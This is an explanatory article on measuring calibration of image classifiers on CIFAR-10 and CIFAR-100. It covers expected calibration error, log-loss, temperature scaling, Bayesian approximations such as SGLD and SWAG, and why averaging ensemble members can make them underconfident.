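# Calibration of Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: what expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood measure

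## CIFAR, predicted probabilities and the two scores

A neural network image classifier gives each picture a probability for every class. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the classes actually occur. For example, if it gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on a thousand pictures, about nine hundred of them should show trucks. Anyone who acts on the probabilities needs them to be calibrated, but those from large neural networks often aren't. Many researchers try to fix this by averaging over several networks instead of relying on one. Bayesian neural networks do this by treating the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as uncertain. Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

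Papers on Bayesian and ensemble methods usually support their claims with two scores computed on the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Log-loss, which most papers call negative log-likelihood, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Lower is better for both, but they measure different things and can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

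### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made them by labelling parts of the 80 million tiny images dataset. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes, such as otter, tulip and lawn-mower, grouped into 20 superclasses.

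CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The test images are divided equally among the classes, with 1,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 100 per class in CIFAR-100.

Neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-100 has an official validation set, a separate group of images for tuning, so researchers who need one must take it from the training or test images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, held back 5,000 training images and trained on the other 45,000. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, used networks that others had trained and split the test set in half, tuning on 5,000 images and scoring on the other 5,000. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that both choices have drawbacks. A network trained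 on 45,000 images is not directly comparable with one trained on all 50,000, and scores from half a test set are noisier. So the "CIFAR-100 log-loss" reported in two papers may come from networks trained on different amounts of data or scored on different images.

### From logits to an averaged prediction

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

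$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

For example, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. With $K$ classes, confidence is always at least $1/K$, which is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

A Bayesian does not settle on one set of weights. Many settings fit the training images about equally well and still disagree about a new picture, and the training data cannot tell which of them is right. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ describes what remains uncertain: it is the probability distribution over weights $w$ given the training data $D$ and a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The ordinary rules of probability then fix the prediction. Since the weights are unknown, the probability of a class $y$ for a new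 image $x$ is its probability under each setting of the weights, averaged according to how plausible that setting is:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

The sum on the right replaces the integral with an average over $S$ sampled sets of weights $w_1, \dots, w_S$. If one sample gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the predictive distribution averages them and gives it 0.7. The probabilities are averaged after the softmax, and averaging the weights or the logits instead would give a different result.

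Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, describe the integral as extremely intractable for real networks, so every method in use approximates it. Each method still produces one list of averaged probabilities per image, so ECE and log-loss apply to it as they do to the output of a single network.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Most work on CIFAR uses top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the true class. The condition is

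$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Among predictions made with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80% are correct.

Classwise calibration applies the requirement to every class, whether or not it is the predicted one. Among all images to which the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.2, a fifth should be frogs, and the same should hold for every other class and probability. Full-vector calibration is stricter still. Among all images that receive the same complete list of probabilities $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, each class $k$ must occur with frequency $q_k$.

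Full-vector calibration implies both of the weaker properties, but the reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a classifier assigns every picture in a large batch the probabilities cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and frog 0.1, when 60% of the pictures are cats, 10% are dogs and 30% are frogs. Top-label calibration is perfect, because "cat" is right 60% of the time. The dog and frog probabilities are swapped, but no statistic based on confidence alone can detect this. The swap does raise the log-loss, which is 1.118, compared with 0.898 for a classifier with the two probabilities in the right order.

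### Expected calibration error

Confidence is continuous, so a test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same value. To check calibration, researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. The bars follow the diagonal if the network is calibrated and fall below it if the network is overconfident. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of images.

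ECE condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean of their confidences. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. Ashukha and colleagues print a formula for $\text{conf}$ that averages the probability of the true class instead, which looks like a slip. Under that formula a perfectly calibrated two-class network with confidence 0.8 on every image would score 0.12, because the mean probability of the true class would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

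Expected calibration error (ECE) was first used for two-class problems in medicine and data mining. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) computed it with ten equal-width bins in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. Later papers usually cite the definition in their 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. The three researchers wanted to compare methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities after training, and they needed a measure separate from accuracy because an accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine classified 99% of the examples correctly but had an ECE of 0.14.

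The ECE of Naeini and colleagues differs from the one used on CIFAR. They binned the predicted probability of the positive class and compared it with the fraction of positives, so an example with a probability of 0.2 went into a low bin. Guo and colleagues extended the measure to many classes by binning confidence and counting correct predictions, so the same example would count as a negative prediction with confidence 0.8. They used 15 bins, and many later papers kept their definition and bin count. A classwise version computes a two-class ECE for each class and averages the results. Vasilev and D'yakonov report that the top-label version, which Guo and colleagues used, remains more common because a separate diagram for each of hundreds of classes is hard to interpret.

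### Log-loss, the Brier score and propriety

For $n$ test images with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The log-loss depends only on the probability that the network gives the true class. A network that gives the true class probability 1 every time has a log-loss of 0. Giving every class the same probability yields $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ on CIFAR-10 and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ on CIFAR-100, which are useful reference points for the values that papers report. The log-loss has no upper limit, and a single image whose true class receives probability 0 makes the average infinite.

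The Brier score uses the squared distance between the list of probabilities and the right answer, written as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p(k \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2.$$

The Brier score cannot exceed 2, so a few very bad predictions affect it far less than they affect log-loss. Ashukha and colleagues divide it by the number of classes, which makes their values ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times smaller on CIFAR-100.

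Log-loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Some natural-looking rewards are not proper scoring rules. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and a forecaster reports $p$. If the reward is the probability placed on whatever happens, its expected value is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating and reporting 1.

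Under log-loss the expected penalty is $-0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln(1-p)$. Its derivative is zero only at $p = 0.8$, where the penalty reaches its minimum of 0.500. Reporting 0.6 raises it to 0.592, and reporting 0.95 raises it to 0.640. In general, if the true probabilities are $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected log-loss exceeds the best achievable value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k / p_k)$, which is zero only when $p = q$. For the Brier score the excess is the squared distance $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. Both rules have long been used outside machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform GJOpen uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The same review notes that the literature has two sign conventions. On CIFAR, some papers report log-likelihood, where higher is better, and others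 report its negative.

ECE is not a proper score. Suppose a classifier gives each class a probability of 0.1 on every CIFAR-10 test image and always predicts the same class, such as "ship". Exactly a tenth of the test images show ships, so its accuracy matches its confidence of 0.1 and its ECE is exactly zero. Its log-loss is 2.303, the same as for guessing uniformly without seeing the images. An ideal classifier that reports the true probability of each class for each image would also have zero calibration error with unlimited data. On 10,000 images, however, chance would leave small gaps between confidence and accuracy in some bins, so its ECE would be worse than the first classifier's.

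Weather forecasters call the useless classifier climatology, such as predicting the temperature in Seattle on 4 July from the historical record for that date. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning they are too spread out to be of much help. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of networks that predict the activity of chemical compounds, calls calibration errors "improper scores" because they do not consider refinement. Refinement is the part of a proper score that remains after perfect recalibration, and it reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. A low ECE alone is therefore not evidence that a classifier is good, and papers that report ECE need to report at least accuracy as well.

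### Ten predictions worked by hand

A two-class example with ten predictions is small enough to check on paper.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Contribution to log-loss (before dividing by 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.511 = 1.022 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 0.357 + 1.204 = 1.561 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 0.105 = 0.421 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.051 + 2.996 = 3.047 |

We split the predictions into two bins at a confidence of 0.75. The lower bin holds four predictions with a mean confidence of 0.65. Three are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The upper bin holds six predictions with a mean confidence of 0.917. Five are correct, so accuracy is 0.833 and the gap is 0.083. ECE is the average gap weighted by bin size, 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.09.

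If all ten predictions go into one bin, mean confidence is 0.81, accuracy is 0.80 and ECE is 0.01. The classifier is the same, but it was underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, and merging the bins lets the two errors cancel. Using four bins, one for each confidence level, gives an ECE of 0.25, partly because a bin of two predictions can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1. How much these effects carry over to bins with hundreds of images depends on the statistics of binning.

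Log-loss does not use bins, so its value does not depend on how the predictions are grouped. When a two-class prediction is wrong, the probability given to the true class is one minus the confidence, so the error at 0.7 contributes $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ and the error at 0.95 contributes $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. The total over all predictions is 6.051, almost half of it from the error at 0.95, and the log-loss is about 0.605.

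### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to repair an overconfident network is to divide all its logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them apart. At $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method with this guarantee among those that apply a linear map to the logits.

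One chooses $T$ by minimising log-loss on held-out images. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is easy because the log-loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out set. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. This can be a serious problem when the held-out set is small, but a CIFAR-10 network with a 6% error rate makes about 300 mistakes on 5,000 images. At the minimum, the log-loss on the held-out images equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the log-loss one would expect if the network's probabilities were correct.

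The method also works without logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer as dividing the logits by $T$. Ensembles need this form because an average of several networks' probabilities has no logits of its own.

For the ten predictions above, the best temperature is about 1.71, although in practice one would not fit the temperature to the same predictions used for scoring. The confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.56, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.85, and log-loss falls from 0.605 to 0.564. ECE with two bins improves a little, from 0.09 to 0.081. ECE with one bin gets eight times worse, from 0.01 to 0.081, so someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that temperature scaling had ruined a well-calibrated classifier. The two versions of ECE now agree because both bins are underconfident, so their errors no longer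 cancel when the bins are combined.

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in deep learning and wrote that they knew of no earlier use for calibrating probabilistic models. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the two-class version to test calibration, with $T = 1$ as the null hypothesis. It is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

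### The 2017 result on CIFAR

The paper by Guo and colleagues made calibration a routine concern for people who train neural networks. Work from 2005 had found that networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet-5, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network of a kind introduced in 2016. They found that the newer network made far fewer errors but that its probabilities were much less well calibrated.

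| Dataset | Network | Error | ECE, 15 bins | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 0.0302 → 0.0093 | 0.4688 → 0.4590 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 0.0460 → 0.0083 | 0.3285 → 0.2102 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 0.0485 → 0.0202 | 1.6639 → 1.6560 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 0.1653 → 0.0126 | 1.4978 → 1.0442 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet was right about 72% of the time. Its ECE was 0.1653, so its average confidence was about 0.89 if it was overconfident in every bin. Adjusting its probabilities with one fitted parameter reduced ECE by more than 90% and log-loss by 30%, without changing any predicted class. The same adjustment barely changed log-loss for LeNet-5, whose confidence was already close to its accuracy.

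The two scores also rank the networks differently in this table. Before scaling, LeNet-5 has the lower ECE on both datasets, but the ResNet has the lower log-loss on both. Choosing by ECE alone would mean picking LeNet-5, which mislabels 45% of the CIFAR-100 test images, over the ResNet, which mislabels 28%. After scaling, the ResNet does better on every measure.

More flexible corrections did worse. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear map of the logits, which on CIFAR-100 has 10,100 parameters fitted to 5,000 images. It raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.2549 and its error to 38.77%. Vector scaling, which uses a separate factor for each class, learned nearly identical factors. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks was close to one-dimensional, meaning that the probabilities were too extreme by about the same factor everywhere.

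They tied the problem to greater depth and width, batch normalization (which stabilises training by rescaling the signals inside a network) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown causes. Their explanation is that these networks are trained to minimise log-loss, and once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower that loss by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 run, the network learned to classify better at the expense of its probabilities, with test error falling from 29% to 27% while test log-loss got worse.

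*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other studies corroborated some of these findings, and adds that differences in overall confidence can hide trends between models until temperature scaling removes those differences. Vasilev and D'yakonov, scoring other people's networks, measured an ECE of 0.0473 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1976 on CIFAR-100 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-110, similar to the 2017 results. Training with focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, reduced these to 0.0161 and 0.0922 at the strongest setting they tested. Overconfidence therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size.

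Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained with mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident. Calibrating these networks requires a temperature below 1. Averaging several of them usually lowers confidence further, which makes their calibration worse.

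## How the approximate posteriors are built and why averaging changes both scores

The methods used on CIFAR approximate the posterior with several sets of weights, called members here. The methods differ mainly in whether the members come from near one solution, a region of weight space where the network fits the training images well, or from several. This affects both log-loss and ECE, because averaging changes the predictions only when the members' predictions differ.

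### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer picks a small random batch of training images, works out which change to the weights would make the correct labels more probable, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The result is a single set of weights. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned this procedure into a sampler, SGLD, by adding random noise to every step:

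$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Bigl(\nabla \ln p(w_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)\Bigr) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_t).$$

The bracket estimates the gradient of the log posterior from a batch of $n$ images out of $N$. Its first term comes from the prior, and its second comes from the batch, scaled by $N/n$ to represent the whole training set. The noise $\eta_t$, whose variance equals the step size $\epsilon_t$, keeps the weights from settling at a peak of the posterior. In the long run, they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

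The random choice of batch also adds noise, which could spoil this result. If the gradient estimate has variance $V$, the batch contributes a variance of $(\epsilon_t/2)^2 V$ to the step, compared with $\epsilon_t$ from the added noise. Their ratio is $\epsilon_t V/4$, which shrinks with the step size. Batch noise dominates early in a run, so SGLD behaves like ordinary training at first. As the added noise takes over, the update approaches Langevin dynamics, a random process whose long-run distribution is the posterior. An exact sampler would also use the whole training set to decide whether to accept or reject each step. Welling and Teh left this test out because the share of rejected steps goes to zero as the steps shrink.

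The step sizes must shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the weights can reach any region from any starting point, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Welling and Teh acknowledged that the shrinking steps make the sampler slower and slower. It worked well in their tests on small models, such as logistic regression and a mixture model with two parameters.

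Deep networks have many separate solutions, and a sampler with tiny steps rarely leaves the one it starts in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, illustrated this with a two-dimensional distribution that has 25 peaks. Four SGLD runs of 50,000 steps each found only 4 of them. Their remedy was to raise the step size again at regular intervals. In a cycle of $L$ steps, it follows a cosine curve from $\epsilon_0$ down to nearly zero and then jumps back:

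$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,((t-1) \bmod L)}{L}\right) + 1\right].$$

The large steps at the start of a cycle move the weights to a new solution, and the small steps at the end sample around it. On the 25-peak distribution, the cyclical version found every peak.

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, divided into four cycles, and kept three samples per cycle. They used ordinary SGD for the first 80% of each cycle on CIFAR-10 and the first 94% on CIFAR-100, then added noise. They also sampled from a tempered posterior (the posterior raised to a power) because this improved the results. On CIFAR-100, the twelve samples formed four clusters in weight space, while twelve samples from ordinary SGLD formed one. Test error rose sharply along a straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles, which suggests that the cycles found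 separate solutions.

Averaging the cyclical samples gave a test error of 20.55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.23% for ordinary SGLD and 23.61% for a single network trained with SGD. The individual cyclical samples were less accurate than the ordinary SGLD samples, but averaging them reduced the error more because they made different mistakes.

### SWAG

In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) fit a Gaussian to weights recorded during SGD training, a method they call SWAG. With a fairly high, constant learning rate (step size), SGD keeps moving around a solution instead of settling. In the CIFAR experiments, they trained for 300 epochs and recorded the weights once per epoch after epoch 160.

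The algorithm keeps a running mean of the weights, $\bar{w}$, and a running mean of their squares, $\overline{w^2}$. Together these give a variance for each weight separately:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \overline{w^2} - \bar{w}^2.$$

For example, if a weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, its mean is 1.0, the mean of its squares is 1.02 and its variance is 0.02. Per-weight variances do not show which weights move together. A full covariance matrix would, but for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights it would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. SWAG instead stores the last $K$ deviations of the weights from their running mean as the columns of a matrix $D$, and uses $DD^\top/(K-1)$ as a low-rank estimate of the covariance. This captures joint movements along at most $K$ directions without forming the full matrix.

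SWAG adds the two estimates and halves the sum. To draw a new set of weights, it computes

$$\tilde{w} = \bar{w} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D z_2,$$

where $z_1$ contains one standard normal random number per weight and $z_2$ contains $K$ of them. The $z_1$ term shifts every weight independently. The $z_2$ term mixes the stored deviations at random, so it shifts weights together in the way that training did. The factor of one half is there because each estimate already includes the variance of every weight, and their plain sum would count it twice. Maddox and colleagues also tried other factors with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.5 and 0.25 worked best.

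Batch normalization layers rescale signals using means and variances stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights change. SWAG therefore recomputes them for each sampled network by passing training images through it. Skipping this step made log-loss much worse. Maddox and colleagues averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks. On CIFAR-100, about three were enough to match the log-loss of the single network with weights $\bar{w}$, but accuracy became stable only at around 30.

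It is less certain how closely this Gaussian resembles the posterior. Its width depends on the learning rate, an optimiser setting that is not part of the posterior's definition. An earlier theory predicts which learning rate would give the right width, but Maddox and colleagues found that the predicted rate was at least ten times too large to use. The theory also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the solution, but in a trained PreResNet-164 it curved downwards in some directions. Within the few directions that SGD explores, the posterior looked roughly Gaussian and SWAG matched its shape. Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions.

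### Laplace, variational inference, dropout and deep ensembles

The Laplace approximation also uses a Gaussian, but it can be added to a network after training. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior there, making it narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply. The full curvature matrix is too large for a deep network, so practical versions keep only its diagonal or a compressed form of each layer's block.

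Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own mean and variance and ignores correlations between weights. Training adjusts these means and variances to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting distribution and the posterior. Maddox and colleagues note that researchers have found such methods hard to train on large residual networks.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time, running each image through the network several times and averaging the predictions. They showed that this can count as a form of variational inference.

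A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained with the standard algorithm from different random starts. Training it takes several times the compute of a single network. McAfee and Barnes (2025) explain in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that, with the usual penalty on large weights, each training run moves toward a local peak of the posterior. The ensemble is therefore a collection of peaks with no spread around them, so even an infinitely large one would not converge to the posterior.

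SWAG, Laplace, mean-field variational inference and dropout all stay near one solution, and so does SGLD in a run of practical length. Cyclical SGLD and deep ensembles use several. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging for Neural Networks*, tested whether it helps more to add solutions or to add samples around each one. They built ensembles of up to 16 networks on CIFAR-10 with three architectures and tried several simple ways of sampling around each solution. Adding solutions lowered the Brier score every time. Adding samples around each one made little or no difference, and averaging ten points from the end of each training run gave almost the same result as using only the last point.

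Holodnak and Wollaber concluded that their simple methods of exploring around a solution produced too little variety, not that such exploration is useless. Averaging three separate SWAG runs lowered log-loss on CIFAR-100 from 0.660 to 0.618, which gives some support to their conclusion. Holodnak and Wollaber also found that ECE sometimes reached its minimum at about three networks and then rose, even as accuracy and the Brier score kept improving.

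### Why averaging cannot raise log-loss above the members' average

Suppose two members give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their log-losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.5, so its log-loss is 0.693.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so its value at the average of several points is never above the average of its values at those points:

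$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \bigl(-\ln p_s\bigr).$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that member $s$ gives to the true class. The inequality holds for every image, and therefore for the whole test set, even if the members are badly calibrated or badly trained. The two sides are equal only if all members give the true class the same probability, so the improvement comes entirely from their disagreement about that probability.

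The same argument works for the Brier score. McAfee and Barnes point out that the improvement equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In a two-class version of the example, the members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82, and the ensemble scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the sum of the variances, which are 0.16 for each class.

The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, so a single member can still do better. In the example, the first member has a log-loss of 0.105, far better than the ensemble's 0.693. In practice, members of a deep ensemble usually perform about equally well and make different mistakes, and McAfee and Barnes report that the ensemble tends to beat every one of them. They saw this in ensembles of 100 networks that predicted the El Niño climate cycle, where most of the gain came from the first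 10 to 20 members.

### Why averaging can make calibration worse

ECE has no such guarantee. Averaging tends to lower confidence, because an ensemble's confidence on an image is never higher than the average confidence of its members. Each member gives the ensemble's predicted class at most the probability it gives its own top class. If the members predict different classes, the ensemble is less confident than they are on average. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as ordinarily trained CIFAR networks usually are, but worsens it when they are already calibrated.

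A small example shows how averaging can change both scores. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that two members each pick the right one 80% of the time, independently of each other, always with confidence 0.8. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and a log-loss of 0.500. They agree on 68% of the images, where the ensemble's confidence is also 0.8. The shared answer is right 94% of the time, however, because two independent predictions that agree are stronger evidence than one. On the other 32% of the images, the ensemble gives each class 0.5, which matches how often each is right.

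The ensemble's ECE is therefore 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.096, although its log-loss has improved to 0.429. Temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$ raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which brings ECE back to zero and lowers log-loss further, to 0.374. Real networks learn from the same images and their errors are correlated, so the effect on CIFAR should be smaller for members of this kind.

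Rahaman and Thiery derived a general formula for two classes. Write $Y$ for the outcome (0 or 1) and $p$ for the predicted probability of 1, and define the deviation from calibration as

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

A calibrated classifier has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, so its DC is zero. A positive value indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. For an equally weighted average of $S$ members,

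$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} \text{DC}(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr].$$

The last sum is positive unless the members always agree. Rahaman and Thiery conclude that averaging calibrated members gives a calibrated ensemble only if the members are identical. The further apart their predictions are, the more underconfident the ensemble becomes. Disagreement between members therefore improves the Brier score but also pushes the ensemble towards underconfidence.

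Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's average confidence over the test set is at most the average confidence of its members. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is therefore at most the members' average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must then be underconfident. The gap between its accuracy and its average confidence is at least as large as the gain in accuracy, and its ECE is at least as large as that gap.

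### What happened on CIFAR

Rahaman and Thiery tested this on the full CIFAR-100 training set with ResNets trained without mixup.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
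| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging them improved both scores. Rahaman and Thiery suggest that early studies mostly looked at overconfident networks, which would explain the common belief that ensembles are inherently calibrated. Once temperature scaling had nearly calibrated each network, averaging raised ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. Accuracy rose by 0.076, so an ECE of at least roughly that size was expected. Log-loss still fell, from 1.07 to 0.859, as Jensen's inequality requires. But calibrating the networks first made the ensemble worse on both scores than averaging them unscaled.

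Most of their experiments used much less data. In one, they trained 30 networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Single networks had an ECE of 0.070 and a log-loss of 1.03. Averaging all 30 improved log-loss to 0.961 but worsened ECE, nearly doubling it to 0.139. Fitting a temperature after averaging brought ECE down to 0.033 and log-loss to 0.910. They fitted the temperature on only 50 validation images, and the resulting ECE varied considerably depending on which images they used (standard deviation 0.019).

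The effect occurs with SWAG and dropout as well as deep ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery trained SWAG and dropout models with mixup on the full datasets and compared single sampled networks with their average. Averaging raised ECE for both methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG and from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) describes the same build-up of underconfidence from mixup and averaging, and reports that a modified form of mixup corrected it on CIFAR-100.

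Wu and Gales trained four architectures on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images and held out 5,000 for fitting temperatures. They compared unscaled ensembles with ensembles scaled in two ways, either with a separate temperature for each member before averaging or with a single temperature after averaging.

| Ensemble | Accuracy | ECE: unscaled / before / after | Log-loss: unscaled / before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
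| LeNet | 49.20% | 0.116 / 0.032 / 0.022 | 1.974 / 1.964 / 1.929 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.32% | 0.025 / 0.021 / 0.018 | 0.670 / 0.691 / 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.69% | 0.016 / 0.016 / 0.016 | 0.631 / 0.631 / 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 83.45% | 0.032 / 0.019 / 0.018 | 0.623 / 0.613 / 0.612 |

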